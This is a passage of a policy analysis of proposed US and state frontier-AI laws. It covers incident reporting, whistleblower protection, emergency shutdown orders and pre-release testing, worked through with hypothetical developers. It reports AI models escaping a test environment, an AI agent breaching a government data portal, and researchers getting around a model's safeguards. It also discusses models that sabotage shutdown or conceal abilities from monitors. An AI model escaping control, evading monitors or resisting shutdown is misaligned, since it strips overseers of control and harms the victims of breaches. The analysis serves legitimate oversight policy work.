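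The July bill's 24-hour reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident that poses an imminent risk. Under a literal reading, the period could start before the developer knows about the danger. In California and New York, it starts when the developer discovers that the incident poses such a risk.

The bill also requires the 72-hour report "except as provided in" the 24-hour provision. A developer could argue that once it has notified the police under that provision, it doesn't have to report to the Under Secretary. The most urgent incidents might then never reach the one federal office set up to understand them, since the bill's reporting section doesn't require the police to pass the notice on. The sponsors presumably want both reports, and a short amendment could make that clear.

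### What the report must contain

An incident report in California or New York must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could probably comply in two sentences: "On March 1, an outsider copied the weights of one of our models, and a person was later injured as a result. The incident did not involve internal use." The developer does not have to identify the model, explain how the intruder got in, or describe its own response.

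The developer also does not have to say when it discovered the incident. The deadline runs from discovery, so an official reading the report cannot tell whether it arrived on time.

The July bill requires much the same information and lets the Under Secretary ask for more by regulation. Critics want the bill to require such a regulation. Representative Moran's House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, already requires more, including the date of discovery, any suspected attacker, the method of attack and the safeguard that failed. A developer would have to include only what it knew at the time, then file supplements as it learned more. California and New York allow amended reports but do not require them.

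### A theft from Cedar, hour by hour

Suppose the July FRONTIER Act is in force in March 2027 alongside the California and New York laws, and thieves steal a model from Cedar, the fictional company with $20 billion in revenue.

| Time | Event | Deadlines that follow |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, March 1, 2 a.m. | An intruder copies the weights of Cedar's best model | None |
| Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. | An engineer notices unusual network traffic | Probably none |
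| Thursday, March 4, 3 p.m. | Logs show that an outsider copied the weights | FRONTIER Act: Sunday, March 7, 3 p.m. |
| Monday, March 8, 10 a.m. | The thieves use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient is hurt | None, because Cedar does not know |
| Wednesday, March 10, 4 p.m. | The hospital's security firm tells Cedar what happened and warns that the thieves are inside two more hospitals | 24-hour notice: Thursday, March 11, 4 p.m. New York: Saturday, March 13, 4 p.m. California: Thursday, March 25 |

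The federal report is due 19 hours before the attack on the hospital. Officials would not know the target, but they could warn likely victims that criminals had a powerful model. California's ordinary report is due 17 days after the attack. The 24-hour notice helps only because other hospitals are still in danger. If the thieves had stopped after the first hospital, California officials might not have received a report until March 25.

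New York and the July bill both allow 72 hours, but their deadlines are six days apart because New York does not count a theft of weights as an incident until someone is hurt. The June draft allows as much time as California but counts the theft itself as an incident, so its report would be due on March 19.

If nobody at Cedar notices the traffic and the company first learns of the theft from the security firm on March 10, the federal deadline moves to March 13 at 4 p.m., the same as New York's, and it is too late to warn hospitals. If the firm does not call until April 10, the federal and New York reports are due on April 13 and California's on April 25. The thieves would have held the model for 40 days before Cedar knew, but Cedar would still have met every deadline by reporting on those dates.

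Missing a deadline could cost Cedar up to $2 million a day under Moran's bill, twice the July bill's maximum.

### What officials do with a report

California's Office of Emergency Services must review each developer's report and may review reports from the public. The office or the attorney general may then forward a report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. New York's office may share reports with other government bodies, must consider sending them to the state attorney general, and may write rules requiring more information after an incident.

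Under the July bill, the Under Secretary must review developers' reports, and state attorneys general may sign up to receive them. The reporting section does not require the Under Secretary to investigate, reply or pass a report to the Secretary of Commerce, who alone could order a halt. One official could therefore read a report of a stolen model and take no further action. Moran's bill would require wider notice, giving the Secretary 48 hours to inform congressional leaders and several committee chairs of any report that showed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

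The public would see very little of the incident reports. California and New York exempt them from their public records laws, and the July bill limits access to staff with a specific need to know. All three provide for yearly summaries with the names removed. California's summaries are due from January 1, 2027, and the New York and federal summaries would start a year later.

### Disclosure in practice

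SB 53's reporting system has run since January 2026, but California does not appear to have published any count of reports. Even a count of zero would be weak evidence that models rarely misbehave, because the law does not require reports of most events in which nobody is hurt.

Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called its narrower approach a mistake after it failed to cover the July escape of OpenAI's models, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). In September, Governor Newsom responded to such incidents by ordering new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, his office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even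 stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

So far, most of what the public knows about incidents has come from victims or from companies that chose to disclose them. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. SB 53 would probably have required much less disclosure. But most of the cases dated from May or June, and a company that discloses voluntarily decides what to include and when.

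An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If the breach counted as a loss of control, a 72-hour rule might have alerted the US government sooner, but not necessarily the Australian government. The reporting provisions in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the July bill do not require a developer to tell the victim, who may be best placed to limit the damage.

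Hugging Face, the victim of the July escape, published its account five days before OpenAI did. If the escape qualified as a reportable incident, the FRONTIER Act would have required OpenAI to inform the Under Secretary within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that it had occurred. But that report would have been confidential, so the public might still have heard from Hugging Face first.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It adds that California must decide early how to sort the information it receives. That decision will matter more if legislators broaden the definition of an incident.

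### Who could investigate

A report contains what the developer knows and is willing to write down. To learn more, an official needs the power to demand records and question people. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no such power, and critics of the July bill complain that the Under Secretary would have no subpoena power either. The Under Secretary could order extra assessments after an incident, but only for the very largest developers, which would exclude Alder.

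Moran's bill provides for subpoenas, sworn testimony and investigations to enforce its reporting requirement. The Secretary could use a subpoena to find out whether Cedar had concealed a theft, but it is less clear whether the Secretary could use one to find out why Cedar's security had failed. Congress went further for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in a 2022 law, which lets the federal cybersecurity agency ask a company about an attack it suspects the company failed to report, and issue a subpoena if it gets no adequate answer.

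#### The aviation model

In American aviation, one agency collects safety reports and another investigates crashes. Pilots and other workers send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates and can issue subpoenas, but people suing for damages cannot use the board's report as evidence.

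People report to NASA because NASA does not punish them, and the NTSB does not have to rely on voluntary reports. The July bill would combine more of these roles in one Under Secretary, who would receive incident reports, write the rules and license the verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). California comes a little closer to the aviation model because its emergency office collects reports while its attorney general sues over violations, but it has no equivalent of the NTSB.

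After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the National Transportation Safety Board investigated and found that the car's software had not been designed to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. A four-item form would have recorded the death and its date, but not the problem with the software.

Federal rules require an airline to preserve wreckage and records for investigators, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to preserve its logs after an incident. Investigators of AI incidents would need such a rule even more than the NTSB does, because a plane crash is hard to hide, while the evidence of a model's escape may exist only in logs on the developer's own computers.

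#### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 as a version of the NTSB for computer security. In 2024 the board reported on how hackers broke into Microsoft's Exchange Online email service. It concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and criticized the company's security culture. The board had no subpoena power, so the case shows that investigators can sometimes learn a great deal through voluntary cooperation.

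The department disbanded the board in January 2025, while it was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telecommunications companies. The department could do this without a vote in Congress because the board was based on an executive order, not a statute. An AI board created the same way could end as quickly, perhaps while investigating a company with ties to the administration. If a statute created the board, Congress would have to vote to abolish it, though the statute would not guarantee it a budget.

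### Protection for employees who report

If Cedar decides an event is not reportable, officials may hear of it only from an employee. California and New York accept reports from members of the public, as would the July bill. The consequences for the employee vary considerably.

SB 53 bars retaliation against "covered employees" who disclose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The employee does not have to show that the company broke the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

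Covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a network engineer who discovers a theft of model weights may not qualify. Protected recipients are limited to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. They do not include the Office of Emergency Services, which runs the state's incident reporting system. California's general whistleblower law may protect both the engineer and a covered employee who reports to that office, but mainly when they report a violation of law.

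New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on the state's general labor law. Illinois protects employees who raise safety concerns and requires confidential channels for doing so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The June federal draft would have protected employees and independent contractors across the AI industry. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists reinstatement and double back pay among the remedies. Bullock still called the lack of effective protection a serious defect, because the draft covered only reports of violations of federal law. State laws often protect such reports already, and dangerous work on a frontier model may be legal. If Cedar had met all its legal duties, the draft would not protect a Cedar researcher who reported a belief that an unreleased model could escape. Bullock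 prefers Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would also cover disclosures of a substantial and specific danger.

Trahan's office had signaled that it might fix the problem, but the July bill dropped the whistleblower provisions. Employees could still report to the Under Secretary, but the bill would not protect their jobs. Combining Grassley's standard with the June draft's coverage of contractors would be better than restoring the draft unchanged.

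### Cost, secrecy and self-incrimination

The sponsors answer complaints about cost by saying that the bill exempts small companies and replaces many rules with one. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Representative Obernolte's office, quotes Representative Scott Peters praising "uniform" standards as an alternative to a 50-state patchwork. The exemption does not cover incident reports, but the forms cost little to complete. The main burden is that a company may need its best security staff to explain a theft to lawyers while they are still trying to stop it, which is a good reason to keep the first report short and require details later.

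The complaint about duplicate reporting is fair. If the federal bill and all three state laws applied to the hospital attack, Cedar would have to report it to five offices, including two in Illinois. California and New York could reduce the duplication, since each may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to its own or stricter, though New York would still require a copy of each report. The July bill's 72-hour rule would probably qualify in both states, but the June draft's 15-day deadline would probably be too slow for New York.

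Companies also worry that reports will leak. The confidentiality rules address this, but the July bill lets every state attorney general sign up for copies, which undermines its own need-to-know rule. Sending the attorneys general a summary, with technical details available on request, would reduce the risk. Removing names from the yearly public summaries may not hide the companies' identities, since so few companies train frontier models.

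The objection about self-incrimination is really about lawsuits, because the constitutional privilege does not protect corporations. California and New York exempt reports from public records requests, but neither act stops the injured patient's lawyers from asking a court for Cedar's report. Cedar's lawyers would therefore advise it to write as little as possible, which the four-item form allows.

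Under Moran's bill, nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and governments could not use the information to regulate or penalize that developer, except to enforce the reporting rule or to address a risk to national security or public safety. The patient could still sue using evidence from elsewhere, such as the hospital's logs. This protection should make reports franker, but it would also cover developers that report late. Congress could protect only reports filed on time, as in aviation, which would give companies a reason to count the deadline from an early suspicion.

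## Emergency orders: when government could stop a model

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). With that method, users could get the model to find security flaws in software and show how to exploit them.

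Export controls govern what foreigners may receive, so the department barred only foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls later in June, and Anthropic restored the models less than three weeks after the directive.

Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, calls the controls a "blunt trade instrument" with no defined risk thresholds and no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, supports a power to halt models but thinks this improvised use of it permanently damaged relations with allies. The controls were also poorly matched to the danger. An American criminal could exploit a software flaw as easily as a foreign criminal could, and customers who used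 the models for translation or accounting also lost access.

An emergency order would replace this kind of improvisation. It depends on an official finding of imminent danger, which an incident may prompt, though most of the proposals do not require an incident.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

Section 8 of the July FRONTIER Act contains one version of this power. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House on the same day, contains another. Anthropic proposed a third in a draft bill that it circulated to a few congressional offices and that Politico published on October 16.

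| Proposal | Who decides | What the government must show | Earliest ordinary court review |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | After a final order |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident" has occurred | Once the order is issued |
| Anthropic draft, October 2026 | Federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophic harm | Before any order |

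Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order requires a written finding with the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging the danger, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need that official's agreement.

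Before a provisional order, the developer normally gets notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. The Secretary may skip these steps if the danger is too imminent, but must explain that decision in writing.

The AI Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to determine that a covered incident "has occurred", after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A covered incident is any of the following:

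- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.
- A model's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

Most of these conditions require no harm, so they are much easier to meet than a catastrophic-risk standard would be. But a covered incident must already have happened. Lieu describes the power as applying to a model that "poses a catastrophic risk", but the bill does not use that standard. A dangerous capability is not a covered incident, so the bill would probably not have authorized an order against Fable 5, although Lieu cites that episode as a reason to pass it.

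The bill might not cover the July escape of OpenAI's models either. It excludes events during red-teaming (simulated attacks to find a system's flaws) and "other structured testing", and OpenAI said the escape occurred during an internal evaluation. The government could argue that the test ended when the models entered Hugging Face's systems, but the bill should make that explicit.

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could stop a model. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the draft uses the same figures as California's definition of catastrophic risk. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

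The SAFE AI Act's emergency power requires a danger that is both "serious" and "immediate". A "serious" danger could include harm to fewer than 50 people, but "immediate" sounds stricter about timing than the FRONTIER Act's definition of "imminent".

California's AB 1 also has a section on emergency shutdown, Mowshowitz notes. The bill, which the state's attorney general formally co-sponsors, would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable successors and then help improve them. If the shutdown power uses the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, California could stop a model because of research it was doing inside the company, before it threatened anyone outside.

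### What an order could stop

The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use, in whole or in part. An order can apply only to particular users, purposes or means of access, or only while a specified safeguard is missing. In June, for example, such an order could have barred the use of Fable 5 for security research until Anthropic repaired the safeguards, while allowing other uses such as translation and accounting to continue.

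"Development" includes training, so the Secretary could interrupt a training run. The developer might object that the Secretary has no power over a model until it crosses the compute threshold and becomes a frontier model. But the bill covers developers from the start of a run that would cross the threshold, which suggests Congress would want the power to apply then too.

Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers any version of the model made by changing its weights, and any later model that learns in substantial part from the original's outputs. Cedar, the invented company with $20 billion in revenue, could not avoid an order by distilling the forbidden model into a smaller one. But the rule on distillation applies only to models developed after Cedar receives the order. It would not cover a small student model that Cedar finished the day before, and if that model took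 fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the Secretary could not name it in an order either.

The emergency power's list of activities omits storage of a model, although the bill's definition of catastrophic risk mentions it. If Cedar retired a dangerous model and left its weights on a badly protected server, there would be no development, deployment or internal use to suspend.

An emergency order is less effective once a model's weights have been published. The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. It doesn't bind an unconnected person who has already downloaded the weights, so the government can stop the developer from distributing more copies but can't recall the existing ones.

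Most of the actions listed in the AI Kill Switch Act concern a model in operation. The Secretary could order a company to stop running the model, cut off some or all users, or shut it down. The list does not mention training, though it is not exhaustive. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, which investigators could examine.

Lieu's bill adds a standing duty that the FRONTIER Act lacks. Companies with at least $500 million in revenue from covered AI would have to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down, and could owe $2 million a day if they did not. Without that ability, a developer could not carry out a shutdown order. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI pointed out in a release from Lieu's office that no law currently guarantees that companies have it. The revenue test would exempt Alder, the invented developer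 with no sales, from both the duty and the shutdown power, whereas the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would apply to every frontier developer.

### How long an order lasts and who reviews it

Suppose the Secretary of Commerce serves Cedar with a provisional order on March 1. The order takes effect at once, and Congress must receive a copy within three days. Cedar has until March 11 to ask for an expedited hearing. If it asks on March 11, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide by April 10.

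The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on April 15, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order. A final order issued that day would last 90 days, until July 14. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time.

At the hearing, Cedar would see the information the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define that phrase. The hearing officer may be someone the Secretary picked, so the department would in effect be reviewing its own decision.

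Cedar would have to wait longer for court review. No court may review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on certain constitutional claims. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse on April 15, Cedar might never get ordinary judicial review of the 45 days it had lost. But the bill does prevent the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order on the same facts.

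Once the order is final, Cedar can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The order normally stays in force during the case. The court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, so a judge could not overturn it merely because Cedar's experts were more persuasive than the government's.

Cedar could also ask the Secretary to withdraw the order, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer. The Secretary would have to withdraw it once the danger was no longer imminent or Cedar had met the order's conditions, so Cedar would have a reason to repair the model as well as to fight in court.

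The AI Kill Switch Act has a simpler procedure. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to reply, and failing to reply counts as a refusal. The company may also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, and the bill does not require it to wait for the Secretary's reply. The bill sets no expiry date for orders, so one could last indefinitely unless the Secretary or a court ended it.

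Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day for each violation under the FRONTIER Act and up to $20 million a day under Lieu's bill. If one model earned all of Cedar's revenue, a 45-day suspension would cost the company about $2.5 billion. Ignoring the order for the same period would cost up to $450 million under the FRONTIER Act if prosecutors charged one violation a day. The fine alone might not deter the company, but the Act also allows up to ten years in prison for anyone who willfully violates an order or directs others to do so.

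### When a danger is imminent

The FRONTIER Act defines "imminent" as "present or impending", which can be read in two ways. On the broad reading, a risk can be imminent long before the disaster happens. If a model could help someone kill thousands of people next year, the risk exists today, so nearly every catastrophic risk would be imminent and the word would add almost nothing. On the narrower reading, the disaster itself must be close. The grammar favors the broad reading, but a court might hesitate to adopt it for a power that the bill reserves for emergencies.

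Federal workplace safety law has a more useful test. It covers dangers that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm immediately, or before the regulator can remove them through ordinary enforcement. The test depends on whether normal procedures would be too slow. For AI, those procedures might be an auditor's next report or a fine for breaking a safety framework.

#### A model that has escaped but done no damage

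Suppose Cedar's best model copies itself to a rented server and runs there outside the company's control. So far it has damaged nothing.

The FRONTIER Act lists escape as one of the causes of catastrophic risk, so the Secretary would mainly have to show that mass harm was foreseeable. If earlier tests had shown that the model could break into hospitals and power companies, the Secretary could probably make the finding. Waiting for an auditor's report would make little sense while the model was loose. If the model lacked such skills, the escape alone would not be enough.

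The resulting order might not help much. The Secretary must find that Cedar's own development, deployment or internal use of the model presents the danger, and a runaway copy is none of these. An order could stop Cedar from running the original, which would be sensible if the original might escape too. The police and the server's owner would have to find the copy and shut it down.

The AI Kill Switch Act gives a model's unauthorized access to its own weights as an example of loss of control. As long as the escape did not happen in a test, the Secretary of Homeland Security could act immediately, without showing that harm was close or even likely. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would decide whether catastrophe was imminent, and each day without further incident after the escape would help Cedar's case.

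#### A model that could help make a weapon

Now suppose Cedar's tests show that its newest model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, but nobody has misused it.

If the model is sold to the public and its filters are easy to get around, a customer could obtain the instructions tomorrow. Making and releasing the pathogen might take another six months, but the government cannot take the instructions back. An order against the model can help only before the model gives them out, so the Secretary should treat the danger as imminent while an order can still help. The FRONTIER Act's definition seems broad enough to allow this.

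The case for stopping internal use is much weaker if only 20 vetted employees can use the model. The Secretary could wait until Cedar prepared to release the model, then block the release and let the testing continue. A release planned for next week is easier to call impending than one Cedar is considering for next year.

The FRONTIER Act covers only assistance with weapons "that is not publicly available", so Cedar might also argue that its model's help isn't covered because a competitor's public model gives the same help. A separate exclusion for public information doesn't count information as public if it is available only from another foundation model. That suggests Congress would reject Cedar's argument, but the bill doesn't repeat this rule in its language on weapons assistance.

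The AI Kill Switch Act gives the government no power in this case because no incident has occurred. Anthropic's draft covers biological weapons, but Cedar's lawyers would argue that thousands of customers had used the model without incident. A judge who took "imminent" to mean that an attack was close might well agree.

Fable 5 resembled this second case, with software flaws in place of a pathogen. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have had to explain in writing how the failed safeguards could foreseeably lead to a catastrophe from a single incident. It might have succeeded, because an attack on a large bank or a power grid could plausibly cost $1 billion. Export controls did not require this explanation.

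### The argument over Anthropic's draft

The draft surprised people partly because Anthropic had already called for a power to halt models, as The Next Web reported in June (*Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). After the leak, a spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026).

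Safety advocates thought the conditions were so demanding that the government could rarely use the power. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the independent evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

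Calvin also argued that the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a frontier model, because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending one over catastrophic risk. Hashim acknowledged that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, much as they can over workplace or chemical hazards. In the reply, which Mowshowitz quotes, Cimino said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used".

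Mowshowitz was unconvinced, arguing that workplace hazards cause ordinary amounts of harm that a court can weigh against the benefits, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. Mowshowitz therefore thought the government should be able to take a model down immediately, with a quick court challenge afterward.

Going to court first need not be slow, because under the workplace safety law that Cimino seems to have had in mind, a judge can issue a temporary order lasting up to five days without notifying the employer. Evidence is a larger problem than speed. The department would have to prove a technical case about an unfamiliar model to a judge with no technical staff, and much of its information would come from an evaluator that the developer had hired. Instructing the judge to weigh the danger of inaction would answer Calvin's objection but would not make the case easier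 to prove.

Cimino also said that the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. Stanciuc reports that the draft would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model. Both statements can be true only if export controls that take a model offline, as they did in June, do not count as a suspension.

Anthropic promised to rewrite the draft's language on preemption, which Cimino called "not precise enough", to make clearer that states could regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. Cimino said it was probably time to re-evaluate the risk thresholds. The company offered only to keep discussing the court's role.

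### The risk of political abuse

An official who can halt a model can also use that power to punish a company or favor its competitors. Anthropic had reason to worry about this. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* recounts that the Defense Department had designated the company a supply chain risk, and that a federal judge in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on March 26. Hashim criticized the draft but saw it as the work of a company trying to protect itself from a capricious administration.

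The July U.S. House bill has several protections against abuse. The Secretary would have to give reasons, notify Congress of every order and publish final orders, with redactions where necessary. Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an official who tried to impose such a restriction another way.

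That last protection depends on the reason the government gives. If the Commerce Department said in June that Fable 5 presented an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have had to use section 8. If it cited a more general threat to national security, it could still have relied on export controls. An official who wanted to avoid section 8's procedures would therefore have reason to describe the danger as less urgent.

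The delay before judicial review is a more serious weakness. A developer may go to court early to argue that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, violates the Constitution. It is unclear whether this exception covers a company's claim that the Secretary was punishing it for its political views, because that claim challenges how the Secretary used the power. Courts are reluctant to conclude that Congress has barred constitutional claims, but a company with its main product offline could not be sure of getting early review.

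Congress could fix this without adopting Anthropic's approach. A provisional order could take effect immediately, as the bill provides, but the developer could challenge it in court within a few days. The order would stay in force during the challenge. The government could therefore stop a dangerous model while it prepared its case, and the Secretary would know that a judge would soon read the evidence.

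Court review does not help when the government only threatens an order. Mowshowitz considers threats an especially serious form of abuse. If the Secretary hinted at a 45-day suspension, Cedar might agree to an unrelated demand, and a judge would have no order to examine. Under the bill, Congress must receive prompt notice of orders but not of the warnings that come before them. Requiring the Secretary to send Congress those warnings too would at least put the written ones on record.

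## Approval before release and limits on the pace of development

Several federal proposals would require a developer to submit to testing or get permission before every release of a covered model, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it. The developer's plan to release the model or, in one proposal, to use it internally triggers the requirement. An emergency order, by contrast, requires a finding that a particular model is dangerous.

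Suppose Cedar, the invented company with $20 billion in revenue, plans to release a model that government testers think could help an amateur make a pathogen. If the law requires only testing, Cedar must cooperate with the testers but may then release the model. If the law sets binding standards, Cedar must improve the model until it meets them. If the law requires a license, Cedar can't release the model until an official approves it, even if the tests found nothing and the official is merely behind schedule.

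### Testing without a veto

The bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced on September 29, 2025, would require testing but sets no standard that a model must pass. It would work as follows:

1. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Energy sets up an evaluation program.
2. Anyone developing a model with more than 10^26 operations takes part and, if the department asks, hands over the model's code, training data and weights.
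3. The department tests the model for risks such as loss of control and use as a weapon.
4. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy sends Congress a plan for permanent oversight, based on what the tests have shown.

A developer that deployed a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The Department of Energy is a reasonable choice to test AI models because its laboratories design nuclear weapons. Their staff can judge whether a model's advice about a warhead is correct, which most private evaluators could not legally do.

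If the department found that Cedar's model was dangerous, it could warn Congress and the public, but this bill would give it no power to refuse the release. The department could still delay a release, because a developer that had not answered a request for its weights would be out of compliance and could not deploy. The bill would mainly produce evidence for a later law. That was a reasonable plan in 2025, when officials had tested few of these models, but it is less attractive now that models have escaped from test environments.

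### Testing against binding standards

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed barring the release of any covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets federal standards. Under her framework, published on October 7 in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write measurable standards for models that could cause catastrophic harm. Models capable of improving themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls would get closer review. The framework is a set of principles, so it does not yet specify which models it covers or how long an audit may take.

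The SAFE AI Act, in the discussion draft of December 2, 2026, also relies on binding standards, but the government would do the testing itself. Hashim and colleagues describe how government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company uses it internally or releases it. The model would have to meet federal standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous.

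Testing before internal use would close the gap that lets Alder, the invented company with no revenue, use an unreleased model without reporting on it. But the draft's final text will need to distinguish clearly between building a model and using it. Engineers run a model thousands of times during training to see how well it works. If each of those runs counted as internal use, the company could not finish the model it had to submit for testing.

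The draft would give the Secretary the emergency power almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after enactment, partly because the standards have to be written first. If the president signed the bill on July 1, 2027, those measures would begin on January 1, 2029. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall nearly fivefold in that time. Hashim considers the delay the draft's biggest problem.

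Congress could shorten the wait by requiring tests immediately and adding the standards later. CAISI already tests unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI under voluntary agreements, so the first mandatory tests would not need a new method. The law would then resemble the Hawley-Blumenthal program for the first year or so, with the Secretary's emergency power as a backstop.

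### A duty of care and liability

The draft that Senate negotiators discussed in September 2026 would give AI developers a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Stan, who relayed the Reuters report. A company whose model was blocked could challenge the decision in federal court.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are running the talks. Klobuchar wants any agreement to require developers to work with government experts to test their models, and the main dispute is over who would run those tests. Cruz described the work as addressing biological or nuclear threats. If the final bill covered only those threats, it might not apply to a model like Fable 5, whose danger was in cybersecurity.

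A duty of care requires a company to be careful without specifying what that involves. Cedar's lawyers would want to know whether a month of testing was enough. A court might decide that years later, after an accident, or the federal standards in the SAFE draft and Cantwell's framework could specify it in advance. A duty of care and federal standards work well together, because a company could use compliance with the standards as evidence of care.

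The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under that description, Hugging Face would probably have had a claim against OpenAI after the July escape, even if OpenAI had built its test environment carefully. Liability gives developers a reason to look for problems that the official tests miss. That incentive is weaker for the largest disasters because a company can't pay more than it has. If a model caused $1 trillion in damage, Cedar's entire annual revenue would cover 2% of it.

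### Evaluators inside the company

An outside auditor sees what the company provides, usually over a few weeks. An evaluator who works inside the company can watch a model change during training, read internal messages about it and notice when staff start using it for new work. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and argued that Congress should require them.

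California's AB 1 would use private evaluators for this work. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes them as independent safety auditors stationed inside the companies. Under the SAFE draft, the evaluators would be government staff, who don't depend on the company for their next contract. But the government would have to recruit them from the same small group of experts that AI companies hire at much higher salaries, and some would expect to work for those companies later.

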